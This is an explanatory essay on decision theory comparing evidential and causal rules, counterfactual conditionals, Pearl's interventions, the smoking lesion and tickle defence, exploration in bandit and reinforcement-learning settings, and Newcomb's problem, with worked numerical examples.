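# Counterfactuals and conditionals in decision theory, and whether agents need to explore

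## Two ways to ask what follows from an act

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. In nearly every version, the agent calculates the expected value of each available act and takes the act with the highest. The versions differ in how they calculate that value, because "what follows from this act" has two readings. The agent can treat the act as evidence and consider what it makes likely, or treat it as a change made from outside and consider what that change would bring about. The two readings give the same answer for most acts, and philosophers have argued since 1969 about the acts for which they don't. A related question is whether an agent can judge acts it never takes, or must sometimes take them on purpose to find out.

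A barometer shows the difference. Its needle falls before a storm, so finding the needle low is a good reason to bring in the washing, but pushing it down with a finger is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the case with three variables. Air pressure affects both the needle and the storm, while the needle has no effect on the storm. The needle and the storm are correlated only through the pressure, so the correlation disappears if an experimenter sets the needle with a random device, regardless of the pressure.

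### Probability and expected utility

A probability here is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident an agent is that something is true. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability that A and B are both true divided by the probability of A. This is equivalent to ruling out every possibility in which A is false and scaling up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. It is undefined when P(A) is zero, which will matter for acts that an agent is certain it won't take. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. Expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

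Suppose that the pressure is low on 30% of days, that the needle tracks it without error, and that a storm comes on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of the rest. The probability of a storm is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. A farmer can cut hay today or wait. Hay cut and dried is worth 10, hay cut and soaked is worth −5, and waiting is worth 2 whatever the weather. Without a barometer, cutting has an expected utility of 0.69 × 10 − 0.31 × 5 = 5.35, so the farmer should cut. If the farmer finds the needle low, the probability of a storm rises to 0.8 and the expected utility of cutting falls to 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, so the farmer should wait. If the needle is low because the farmer's child has just pushed it down, the probability of a storm is still 0.31 and cutting is still worth 5.35, so the farmer should cut despite the low needle.

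*From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, a 1993 paper by the computer scientist Judea Pearl (Pearl 2013), gives an even plainer example. In a drought, it matters a great deal whether one found the ground wet or watered it. Finding the ground wet is evidence about the natural process that wetted it, but watering it oneself provides no such evidence.

### "If he did" and "if he had"

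English grammar marks the same difference. The usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) takes from the philosopher Ernest Adams, is a pair of sentences about President Kennedy's murder. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows, because Oswald acted alone. The first sentence is an indicative conditional, and a speaker who uses it keeps what is known about the case and adds the supposition as new information. With the second, a subjunctive or counterfactual conditional, the speaker considers how history would have gone if Oswald had not killed Kennedy.

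The word "counterfactual" is slightly misleading, because the "if" part may be true. A doctor can say that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have exactly the symptoms he has now, and mean it as evidence that he took arsenic. The "if" part may also be true when someone is weighing a decision. A farmer who considers what would happen if he were to cut the hay today may well go on to cut it.

It is harder to say what makes a counterfactual true. When we say "If I had struck this match, it would have lit," we assume that the match is dry and the room has oxygen in it. But we can't hold every actual fact fixed, since one of them is that the match stayed unlit. In 1947 Nelson Goodman tried to specify which facts to keep, but could not find a way to do so without relying on further counterfactuals.

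Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, writing separately around 1970, answered using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. On their account, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in the closest worlds where A holds, meaning those that differ least from the actual world. Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single closest world, while Lewis allowed ties. Both versions explain why adding a condition to the "if" can make a true conditional false. The closest worlds where I strike the match have oxygen, so the closest worlds where I strike it in a room without oxygen are different, more distant ones.

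The truth of a counterfactual then depends on which worlds count as closest to ours. Lewis at first took closeness to be ordinary overall similarity, and Kit Fine gave a counterexample in 1975. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is far more like ours than a world after a nuclear war. Lewis replied that avoiding large breaches of natural law matters most, followed by keeping the largest possible stretch of history exactly as it was, and then by avoiding small breaches. Approximate likeness counts for little or nothing. The short circuit is a small breach that achieves only approximate likeness, so the world with the war is closer. But this ranking has trouble with coin tosses. If you decline a bet on heads and the coin lands heads, a friend may tell you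 that you would have won. The friend is holding the result of the toss fixed, although it came after the point where the imagined history branches off from the real one. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases.

This puzzle about language also matters to an agent making a choice, because to judge an act by its closest worlds, the agent must settle which facts stay fixed when the act changes. Much of the dispute over Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice, is about which facts those are.

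### The two rules

Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes the act as news. In the form that Richard Jeffrey gave it, the value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × u(O)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O and u(O) is the utility of each. This is the act's conditional expectation: the utility the agent expects on learning that it takes A. EDT is the rule of choosing the act for which it is highest.

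Causal decision theory (CDT) puts a counterfactual in place of the conditional probability. It is rational, wrote Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, for a person to ask of each act "what would happen if he performed that act". With A □→ O for "if A were done, O would follow", their formula is

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × u(O)

An act's counterfactual expectation is the utility the agent expects would result if it took the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest counterfactual expectation, where the counterfactual tracks the act's causal effects.

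The two rules differ only in the weights they put on outcomes, so they agree whenever an act gives no evidence about things it does not affect, as with cutting hay. Even EDT does not recommend pushing barometer needles up to keep storms away, because the act to condition on is "I push the needle", and idle pushes by hand are not correlated with the pressure. The rules can disagree only when the act is itself a symptom, as in the story of a gene that both inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer.

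Gibbard and Harper's formula makes the strong assumption that, for every act, there is a fact about which outcome it would have had. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows what goes wrong without it. Suppose someone offers you a bet on a coin toss that costs $100 and pays $1 if you win. If you took the bet, you would lose either $99 or $100. But if there is no fact about how the coin would have landed, the counterfactuals "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both false. Each gets probability zero, so the bet's expected utility is zero, the same as that of declining it.

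Lewis repaired this by letting the counterfactuals concern chances. His agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses about what chance each outcome would have under each available act, and uses those probabilities to average each act's value over the hypotheses. Brian Skyrms used hypotheses about factors outside the agent's influence. Howard Sobel and James Joyce used imaging, which moves the probability of each possible world to the world that might have been actual there if the agent had done the act, or spreads it over several such worlds. Gallow argues that these are all counterfactual theories, and proves that they coincide under suitable assumptions about which facts the counterfactuals settle.

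Conditioning on a low needle eliminates the high-pressure worlds, which held 70% of the probability, and raises the probability of a storm from 0.31 to 0.8. Imaging on a low needle instead moves the high-pressure worlds' probability to worlds where the pressure is still high but something has pushed the needle down, so the probability of a storm stays at 0.31.

Jeffrey's formula would also be a sum over "if" sentences if the probability of "if A, C" always equaled P(C | A). Lewis proved in 1976 that no conditional with a fixed meaning satisfies this equality in general, and *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* (Lewis 1986) gives a short version of the argument. If the equality holds both before and after the agent learns whether C is true, then "if A, C" must have probability 1 once the agent learns C and 0 once the agent learns not-C, so its probability beforehand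 must be P(C). But by the equality it was also P(C | A), so A never has any bearing on C, which is absurd. Lewis had been tempted by the idea in an abandoned textbook manuscript of 1969, which Schwarz discusses. The proof doesn't rule out a conditional whose meaning shifts with the evidence, and *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context* (2014) gives models in which a version of the equality for such conditionals is consistent.

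### Deleting an equation

Pearl objects that Gibbard and Harper take the probabilities of counterfactuals as given, without explaining how an agent could store them or how they relate to the probabilities of ordinary statements. A farmer has some idea how often it rains, but it is unclear where the farmer would get a probability for "if the needle were low, there would be a storm".

His own answer is a model of what depends on what. A structural equation gives the value of one variable as a function of its direct causes and a random term, written ε, for everything the model leaves out. For the barometer there are three:

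pressure := ε₁

needle := pressure

storm := f(pressure, ε₂)

The sign := shows which variable determines the other. In the second line, the pressure determines the needle's position, not the reverse. If := were an ordinary equals sign, the line could be read in either direction.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts its links to its usual causes. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) describes this as "deleting the equation for the variable that is intervened upon" and putting the chosen value wherever that variable appears in the other equations. Pearl writes setting the needle to low as do(needle = low). The intervention deletes the second line, which is the needle's equation. The needle does not appear in the third line, so the probability of a storm is still 0.31, whereas P(storm | needle = low), computed with all three lines, is 0.8. In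 this notation, an agent following EDT picks the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), where E is expected value and U is utility, and an agent following CDT picks the a with the highest E(U | do(A = a)).

Real manipulations don't always qualify as interventions. An experimenter might set the barometer needle by hand but let the air pressure influence the choice of setting, so needle and storm would stay correlated. Or a doctor might hand out a useless drug, and the patients recover because they were given a pill. The doctor's act then affects the outcome, but not through the drug. An intervention has to be surgical, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, meaning that it affects anything downstream only through the variable it sets.

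The structural account differs less from the closest-world account than the vocabulary suggests. Huber proves in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* that, in models without causal loops, the probabilities after an intervention are imaging probabilities. The closest-world account covers more sentences. Pearl (2017) concedes in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* that the structural account had no reading for "had X been 1 or 2", and he borrows imaging to supply one. The equations add a definite answer to Goodman's question of which facts to keep, namely those that are not downstream of the deleted equation.

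One can even express an intervention as ordinary conditioning. Pearl's 1993 paper adds a switch to the model, with settings such as "idle" and "hold the needle low", and conditions on the switch. This fits the argument of *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) that causal questions need no tools from outside probability. But one still has to make a causal assumption, namely that the switch is independent of the pressure and directly affects only the needle. Bradley (2021), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, answers Pearl's complaint without equations. He takes the probability of a counterfactual to be the conditional probability that one expects a faultless and fully informed expert to have. An expert who already knew the pressure would learn nothing about the storm from the needle, so this too gives 0.31. But one has to know what such an expert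 would know, which is much the same knowledge in another form.

So the complaint is fair, and Pearl's reply works only if the equations are right, which a record of past weather can't guarantee. If the third line were storm := f(needle, ε₂) instead, the needle would cause the storm. Because the needle has always copied the pressure, this model fits every past observation as well as the true one, but under do(needle = low) it gives a storm a probability of 0.8. Background knowledge about barometers rules this model out. An agent without that knowledge could never tell the two models apart by watching, but it could by pushing the needle a few dozen times.

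### Trying acts out

Exploration means taking acts in order to learn about them, or in a way that lets one learn. It has two forms that are easy to confuse. In exploration for information, the agent takes an act that looks worse now because it expects what it learns to make up for the loss. In forced exploration, a built-in rule or random device makes the agent sometimes take acts it does not think best, regardless of what it expects to learn.

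Suppose an agent has two levers. The first pays 5 on every pull. The agent thinks the second has a 10% chance of paying 10 every time and a 90% chance of paying 2 every time. Pulling the second lever once has an expected payoff of 2.8, which is 2.2 less than the first lever pays. But it also gives the agent a 10% chance of finding an extra 5 on every later pull, which is worth 0.5 per remaining pull. The agent should therefore explore for information only if at least five pulls remain after the trial.

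Forced exploration happens regardless of this arithmetic. An agent that must pull a random lever one time in a hundred has the same chance of doing so on its last pull, and it keeps exploring long after it knows that the second lever pays 2. This lowers its total payoff, but it helps when the agent's beliefs are wrong. If the agent starts out certain that the second lever pays 2, a trial has no value to it, let alone 2.2, however many pulls remain, so it never tests that belief. A random device can make it try the lever whatever it believes. Randomizing also serves the same purpose here as in the barometer experiment. When chance picks the act, the act is not a symptom of anything else, so the average payoff after it estimates what the act causes.

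### What counts as behaving well

Whether an agent needs any of this depends on what we want from the agent, and the literature is often vague about that. Sjölander complains that authors often rank one decision theory above another without saying what counts as good performance. At least three standards are in use.

The simplest way to judge a decision rule is to describe a single choice in full and compare what agents with different rules get from it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, want a procedure that takes the description of a problem and identifies the best act available. They observe that "best" already refers to what would happen under acts the agent does not take, so the standard depends on the very thing the theories dispute. Sjölander proposes comparing whole populations instead, each under a hypothetical intervention that makes all its members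 follow the same theory. This comparison is at least explicit, but a defender of another theory can reject it.

For choices that repeat, the usual standard is regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with always taking the best act. An agent does well by this standard if its regret grows more slowly than time, so that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the levers give rewards of 5 and 2, an agent that pulls the worse one every hundredth round loses 30,000 over a million rounds, and its average loss stays at 0.03 per round. An agent that pulls the worse lever only on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does so 20 times in a million rounds and loses 60. An agent can have low regret in the long run and still do very badly at the start, so low regret doesn't show that it would do well on a problem it faces only once.

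The most demanding standard requires the agent to have true beliefs about the acts it doesn't take. Suppose someone always pulls a lever that pays 5, firmly believing that the other lever would cost them 100. If the other lever actually pays 2, this belief is badly wrong but harmless, and they have no regret. If it pays 8, they miss out on 3 with every pull and have no way of noticing, because their belief and experience are the same as before.

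## When an act is a symptom of something that matters

The smoking lesion is a standard test of EDT and CDT. In this story, a gene, called the lesion, inclines people to smoke and separately gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Someone who knows all this and enjoys smoking, but doesn't know whether they have the lesion, has to decide whether to smoke.

Suppose that half of all people have the lesion. Of those, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. Cancer strikes 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it, whether or not they smoke. Smoking is worth 10 and cancer costs 100. Among 1,000 people we would then expect to find:

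| | With the lesion | Without it | Cancer cases | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 400 | 100 | 320 + 10 = 330 | 66% |
| Abstainers | 100 | 400 | 80 + 40 = 120 | 24% |

The conditional expectation of smoking is 10 − 0.66 × 100 = −56, and that of abstaining is −0.24 × 100 = −24. On these figures, EDT recommends abstaining.

To compute the counterfactual expectations, we delete the equation that makes smoking depend on the lesion. If an intervention made all 1,000 people smoke, 500 of them would still have the lesion, and 400 + 50 = 450 would get cancer. Smoking is therefore worth 10 − 0.45 × 100 = −35. If an intervention made everyone abstain, the same 450 people would get cancer, so abstaining is worth −45, and CDT recommends smoking.

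Conditioning misleads here because it compares two different groups. Four-fifths of smokers have the lesion and only one-fifth of abstainers do, which accounts for the whole difference in their cancer rates. Deciding to abstain doesn't change whether someone has the lesion. Statisticians call this problem confounding. A common cause of an act and an outcome, known as a confounder, makes the two correlated even if the act has no effect on the outcome. Comparing people with the same lesion status removes the problem. Among people with the lesion, smokers average −70 and abstainers −80. Among people without it, smokers average 0 and abstainers −10. The agent belongs to one of these groups, and smoking is better by 10 in both.

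### If everyone followed the same rule

Sjölander wants to judge decision theories by how well whole populations would do under them, and he applies this standard to the smoking lesion. Agents act on their beliefs about expected utility, which may be wrong, so he separates those beliefs from the facts. His structural equations include a variable M for an agent's model of the world and a variable D for the decision theory the agent follows. Each agent applies its theory to the expectations that M gives.

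Sjölander scores a theory by imagining a legislator who can get everyone to follow it, for example through education. The score of theory d is E(U | do(D = d)), the average utility that would result. He assumes that agents' models are correct about the expectations their theory tells them to compare, and that a theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. The second assumption would fail if, say, following CDT made people so introspective that they became unhappy.

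Under these assumptions, CDT does at least as well as EDT. Everyone who follows the same theory compares the same correct figures and so takes the same act. Since the theory affects utility only through this act, the population's average utility is the act's counterfactual expectation. CDT picks the act with the highest counterfactual expectation, so no theory that has everyone take the same act can do better. With the figures above, CDT agents all smoke and average −35, while EDT agents all abstain and average −45. The original mixture of smokers and abstainers averages −40. The EDT agents don't get the −24 that made abstaining look attractive, because half of them still have the lesion.

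The proof is short because the measure scores theories by exactly what CDT maximizes, which gives defenders of EDT a reason to reject the measure. In this problem, though, simple observation would give the same ranking. Sjölander's main model assumes that the lesion affects neither the theory people follow nor their beliefs, so half of each theory's followers have it. Someone who watched the EDT and CDT followers in a mixed population would therefore also find averages of −45 and −35.

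Sjölander points out that, under the same assumption, an EDT or CDT agent's choice depends only on its theory and its model, so if the lesion influences neither, it can't influence whether the agent smokes. The difference between the 80% and the 20% must come from people who follow some other rule, or none. If everyone followed EDT or CDT, the lesion wouldn't affect who smokes. The EDT agents are therefore relying on a correlation among people who choose differently from them. If everyone switched to EDT, nobody would smoke, so the conditional expectation of smoking would be undefined, and that of abstaining would be −45.

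Both theories, as Sjölander defines them, compare averages for a population, and an agent's own prospects may differ from the average. His alternative, personal decision theory, tells each agent to take the act that would give that agent the highest utility. Suppose that smoking suits 70% of people and abstaining suits the other 30%, and that people get a utility of 1 if they do what suits them and 0 otherwise. If everyone followed CDT, they would all smoke and the average utility would be 0.7, compared with 1 if everyone followed personal decision theory. Sjölander proves that no theory can do better under his assumptions, but its followers must know exactly what each act would bring them, which few people do. One of his assumptions, that a theory matters only through its acts, fails in Newcomb's problem because the predictor may respond to the theory itself, and there EDT can score higher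 than CDT.

### The tickle defence

An agent that knows it follows EDT already has some evidence about why it would smoke, which the figures for the general population don't reflect. The standard defence of EDT builds on this kind of self-knowledge. As Schwarz writes in the 2021 blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, almost everyone agrees that abstaining is the wrong choice. The usual reply is that EDT, properly applied, doesn't recommend it. The forum post *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* dissents, arguing that this reply doesn't apply to the standard medical case but that evidential reasoning gives the right answer there anyway.

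This reply is known as the tickle defence. A tickle is a feeling that reliably reveals a hidden cause, such as a craving that comes from the lesion. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey developed the defence in the early 1980s. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) sets out Eells's version in terms of probabilities, roughly as follows.

1. The agent believes that the lesion can influence its choice only through its beliefs and desires.
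2. The agent knows what its beliefs and desires are. Call this knowledge T.
3. Given T, then, the lesion makes no difference to how likely the agent is to smoke: P(smoke | T, lesion) = P(smoke | T, no lesion).
4. Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so given T, smoking makes no difference to how likely the lesion is: P(lesion | T, smoke) = P(lesion | T, abstain).
5. The probability of cancer depends only on the lesion, so given T it is the same for both acts. Smoking has the higher conditional expectation, because the agent enjoys it.

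Eells supported the first premise by claiming that if a hidden cause makes a rational person smoke, it must do so by giving them beliefs and desires that make smoking the best choice (quoted in Huttegger 2023, *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*). The cause might also change their decision rule, but Eells thought this effect would be negligible compared with that of their training and general make-up.

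Suppose we add an urge to smoke to the example. 87.5% of people with the lesion have the urge, compared with 12.5% of people without it, and 90% of people with the urge smoke, compared with 10% of the rest. The smoking rates are the same as before, 80% with the lesion and 20% without. An agent that feels the urge has an 87.5% chance of having the lesion and a 71.25% chance of cancer, whether or not it smokes. Its conditional expectation is −61.25 for smoking and −71.25 for abstaining. For an agent without the urge, the values are −8.75 and −18.75. EDT now recommends smoking in both cases, because once the agent knows whether it has the urge, its choice gives no further evidence about the lesion.

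In Jeffrey's version, an agent acts on the beliefs and desires it has at the end of deliberation, and should choose the act it will rate highest in news value once it has decided. By then the agent knows what it is about to do, so the act gives it little new information. This version doesn't mention common causes. Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), a book-length defence of EDT, also endorses the tickle defence.

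### Objections about self-knowledge

Bas van Fraassen questioned the premise that the lesion must work through beliefs and desires. It might instead affect whether people carry out their intentions, so that someone decides not to smoke but lights a cigarette anyway. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* describes his version with two prisoners, each deciding whether to inform on the other. Either may slip and do the opposite of what they chose, and their tendencies to slip are correlated. Even if a prisoner knows their own beliefs, desires and intentions perfectly, their act is still evidence about what the other prisoner does.

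Ahmed replies that people in this position are really choosing between trying to smoke and something like not smoking. Trying to smoke is no evidence of the lesion, so EDT recommends trying. Schwarz agrees, and the reply does answer the objection. But the agent's options are now partly mental, so a record of who smoked no longer provides the probabilities it needs.

The premise that agents know their own beliefs and desires has drawn more criticism. David Lewis accepted that the defence works for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also be useful to partly rational agents, who may not be able to tell how strong their desires are before they act. Huttegger answers that we should compare each theory at its best. CDT also requires things that real people fail to do, such as identifying and weighing every relevant causal relationship.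 He adds, following Stalnaker, that if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs, and that an agent may know its own mind without being able to describe it.

Schwarz doubts that even an ideal agent needs to know its own beliefs and desires. Decision theory asks agents to take the act that is best by their actual beliefs and desires, and they could do so reliably without knowing what those are. Ahmed suggests that agents would gain this knowledge by deliberating, because someone who decides to smoke thereby learns of their desire. Schwarz replies that they would learn it too late. Until the agent has made up its mind, smoking would still be bad news. Once it is certain that it will smoke, smoking is no longer news, but abstaining then has probability zero, so the expected utility conditional on abstaining is undefined.

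Ahmed also has an argument that requires less self-knowledge. Suppose you know that smoking is worse news than abstaining, and that if you abstain, you will do so for that reason. Then abstaining would show only that you are inclined to follow EDT, which has no bearing on whether you have the lesion. So smoking isn't worse news, which contradicts the supposition.

Schwarz responds with a case in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. You don't have the gene, but you don't know this, and you can't tell how strong your desire is. Everyone with the gene smokes, so abstaining would be excellent evidence that you don't have it, and EDT tells you to abstain. Ahmed's argument doesn't apply, because you don't know whether smoking is bad news by your own standards. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that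 the case is coherent, and it is strange not to know whether you would accept cancer for the sake of smoking. If the case is coherent, the tickle defence fails even for some agents whose choices always fit their desires.

Brian Skyrms raised a difficulty about how deliberation leads to self-knowledge. He and Huttegger work with Newcomb's problem, but the argument carries over to smoking. As the agent deliberates, it leans further towards whichever act has the higher conditional expectation. Skyrms assumed that the acts give less and less evidence about the hidden cause as the agent becomes certain of what it will do. Suppose an undecided agent starts with the population's figures, so that the probability of the lesion is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. The agent leans towards abstaining, and as it becomes surer of abstaining, this difference of 0.6 shrinks. When the difference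 reaches 1/7, the two acts tie, because the extra risk of cancer then lowers the expectation of smoking by 1/7 × 0.7 × 100 = 10, exactly what smoking is worth. If the agent became any surer of abstaining, smoking would have the higher expectation and the agent would lean back towards it. So the agent remains almost certain that it will abstain but never fully decides. An agent that was nearly certain to smoke from the beginning would end up smoking.

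Huttegger attributes the problem to the assumption that the agent learns about itself only by becoming certain of an act. In his model, the difference keeps shrinking as long as the agent reflects on its own attitudes, even while the acts are tied. Once the difference shrinks slightly further, smoking becomes better, and the agent ends up certain that it will smoke. Any difference below one-seventh is enough, so the agent doesn't need perfect self-knowledge.

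This repair doesn't work for an agent whose choices depend on something it can't access through reflection. Huttegger describes agents as acting "with integrity" when their choices rest purely on their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they endorse. He thinks it isn't irrational for agents to doubt that they act this way. But he thinks EDT and CDT conflict only for agents who have this doubt and therefore don't expect to be fully effective.

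Khan finds that the repair also fails when neither act is better in every case. In Death in Damascus, a woman learns that Death will come for her tomorrow in the city where he has predicted she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Fleeing lowers her utility by 1, and surviving adds 10. EDT recommends staying, since Death will probably find her either way and fleeing lowers her utility. Under one form of CDT, she flees with probability 0.474. Even if her choice were no evidence of where Death will be, the better act would still depend on where she expects him. Khan shows that the outcome of deliberation can then depend on exactly how the agent's self-knowledge grows. This doesn't matter in the smoking lesion, because smoking is better with or without the lesion.

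### Learners that know why they acted

Reinforcement learning is the study of programs that use rewards to learn which acts to take. Such a program often estimates the value of an act by averaging the rewards that followed it, which estimates a conditional expectation. In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) ask when this gives the causal answer, and their conclusion is close to the tickle defence.

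They call a set of observed variables action sufficient if it includes every direct cause of the act. If X is such a set, then for any outcome Y,

P(Y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y | X = x, do(A = a))

A causal model calculates the probability of a complete course of events by multiplying together the probability of each variable's value given its direct causes. An intervention removes the act's factor from this product. Conditioning keeps that factor, but once we fix the act and its direct causes, it is the same number in every product, so it cancels when we rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, and conditioning gives the same probabilities as intervening. Schulte and Poupart prove that the same holds for an act's long-run value, which includes later rewards.

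Their example is a hockey player who shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A shot scores if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is not healthy. The player and the goalkeeper are each healthy half the time. A coach who can't see the player's health will find that half of the close-range shots score. But if the coach ordered the player to shoot whenever close to the goal, only a quarter of the shots would score, because the player would be unhealthy half the time. A player who knows they are healthy gets one-half from both calculations.

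Schulte and Poupart argue that a program learning from its own experience is in the player's position, because "an agent is transparent to itself". This is Eells's premise about self-knowledge, and it is easier to defend for software than for a smoker, since a designer can record every input to the program's choice. A program that learns from someone else's behavior may be in the coach's position. For example, it might study drone footage of human drivers who brake when they see the brake lights of the car in front, but the footage doesn't show the lights. A later version of the paper, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart 2025), states the condition in terms of policies, meaning rules for choosing acts. Conditional probabilities are causal if the learner could itself carry out the policy that produced the data, and may mislead if it couldn't.

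But knowing the causes of one's acts doesn't supply missing data. The hockey player never shoots when unhealthy, so P(score | close, unhealthy, shoot) is undefined. Although the player's experience isn't confounded, it provides no evidence about whether such a shot would score.

### A casino that exploits its players' habits

An agent that can't observe what influences its choices can miss the best way to act, even if it experiments well. This is clearest in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown payoffs. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) models the standard bandit causally, treating a pull of lever x as the intervention do(x). A hidden common cause may influence both the payoff and the lever the agent would pull by default. Standard bandit algorithms estimate E(Y | do(x)), the average payoff Y from pulling lever x, and settle on the lever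 with the highest average.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a casino where this fails, an example that goes back to a 2015 paper by Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl. The slot machines stand in pairs, one blinking and one quiet. A player arrives at one of them and can stay or switch to the other. Sober players prefer quiet machines and drunk players prefer blinking ones, but they aren't aware that this is why they choose as they do. The casino knows, and its machines can tell whether a player is drunk. It sets the chances of winning accordingly:

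| Player | Machine on arrival | Natural choice | Chance of winning by following it | Chance of winning by going against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Quiet | Stay | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Switch | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Quiet | Switch | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Stay | 20% | 40% |

The four situations are equally common, so players who do what comes naturally win 15% of the time. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. When inspectors assign players to machines at random, they find that staying wins (10 + 50 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 30% of the time, and so does switching. The casino therefore passes the test, even though its ordinary customers win at half the required rate.

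The random trial correctly estimates what each choice causes on average. But the averages are equal, so they provide no reason to prefer either choice. Bareinboim and colleagues tested several standard bandit algorithms on the problem, and none did better than a coin flip, however long it ran.

A player can do better by noticing which choice they are about to make and then making the other one. This wins (50 + 50 + 40 + 40) / 4 = 45% of the time, and the player doesn't need to know about drink or blinking lights. They can discover this by recording their first inclination on each visit and then tossing a coin to decide what to do. They will find that they won 15% of the time when the coin agreed with their inclination and 45% when it didn't.

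Bareinboim and colleagues call the general rule the counterfactual decision criterion. An agent inclined to take act x′ should take the act x that maximizes

E(Yₓ | X = x′)

where Yₓ is the payoff it would get from x. They prove that the best policy that takes the inclination into account is never worse than the best policy that ignores it, because an agent can always disregard its inclination. The two do equally well if no hidden cause links the inclination to the payoffs. Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, extends the method to sequences of acts.

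This applies the tickle defence. In both cases, the agent's inclination is evidence about a hidden cause, so the agent should take it into account before comparing its acts. In the smoking lesion, this corrects a misleading comparison, but an agent that already uses counterfactual expectations gains nothing from it, since smoking is better by 10 either way. In the casino, the best act depends on the inclination, so both EDT and CDT agents need to consider it. For a player inclined to stay, staying wins 15% of the time and switching wins 45%, whether the player conditions on the act or intervenes, provided the coin chooses the act.

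The casino also shows that regret depends on what we compare the agent with. A player who chooses at random has no regret compared with the best single act, since always staying also wins 30% of the time. But the same player wins 15 fewer times in every 100 plays than one who makes the best use of their inclinations.

The trick works only as long as a player's first inclination depends on drink and blinking lights. A player who habitually goes against their inclination may start to feel drawn to the other machine from the start, and then they can no longer tell from the inclination which machine pays more. The trick would also fail if the casino could foresee the player's final choice and lower the payout on that machine.

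### Two jobs for random trials

Random trials supply data about acts that an agent would otherwise neglect, and they make an act independent of its usual causes. An agent may need only one of these. The hockey player who knows their own health has no confounding to remove, but must take some shots while unhealthy to learn how those turn out. The record of 500 smokers and 500 abstainers has plenty of data about both acts, but it is confounded, and more data of the same kind would not fix that. If a coin decided who smoked, about half of each group would have the lesion and 45% of each group would get cancer. The averages would then be −35 for smokers and −45 for abstainers, which are the counterfactual expectations.

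Removing confounding in this way requires keeping the random trials separate from the rest of the record. Suppose a coin decides whether 1% of people smoke, and everyone else follows their own inclination. The coin-tossers still average −35 if they smoke and −45 if they abstain. But in the whole record, 79.7% of smokers have the lesion, barely less than before, and the averages are −55.8 for smoking and −24.2 for abstaining. An agent that occasionally randomizes but pools all its experience will therefore draw the wrong conclusion, even though it has data on every act.

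## Newcomb's problem and what a counterfactual holds fixed

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, replaces the smoking lesion's common cause with a forecast, and the act is now evidence of something good rather than bad. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, has already forecast what the agent will do. She put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent knows all this, wants only money and plays only once.

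The conditional expectations are

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

so EDT recommends taking one box. An intervention on the choice leaves the prediction as it was. If p is the agent's probability that the million is there, the counterfactual expectation is p × 1,000,000 for one box and p × 1,000,000 + 1,000 for both. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, by a margin of $1,000, whatever p is.

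The theories disagree even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability r, EDT recommends one box when r × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − r) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, or r is above 0.5005. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal (2026) doubts this in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. At 60%, the conditional expectations are still $600,000 for taking one box and $401,000 for taking both.

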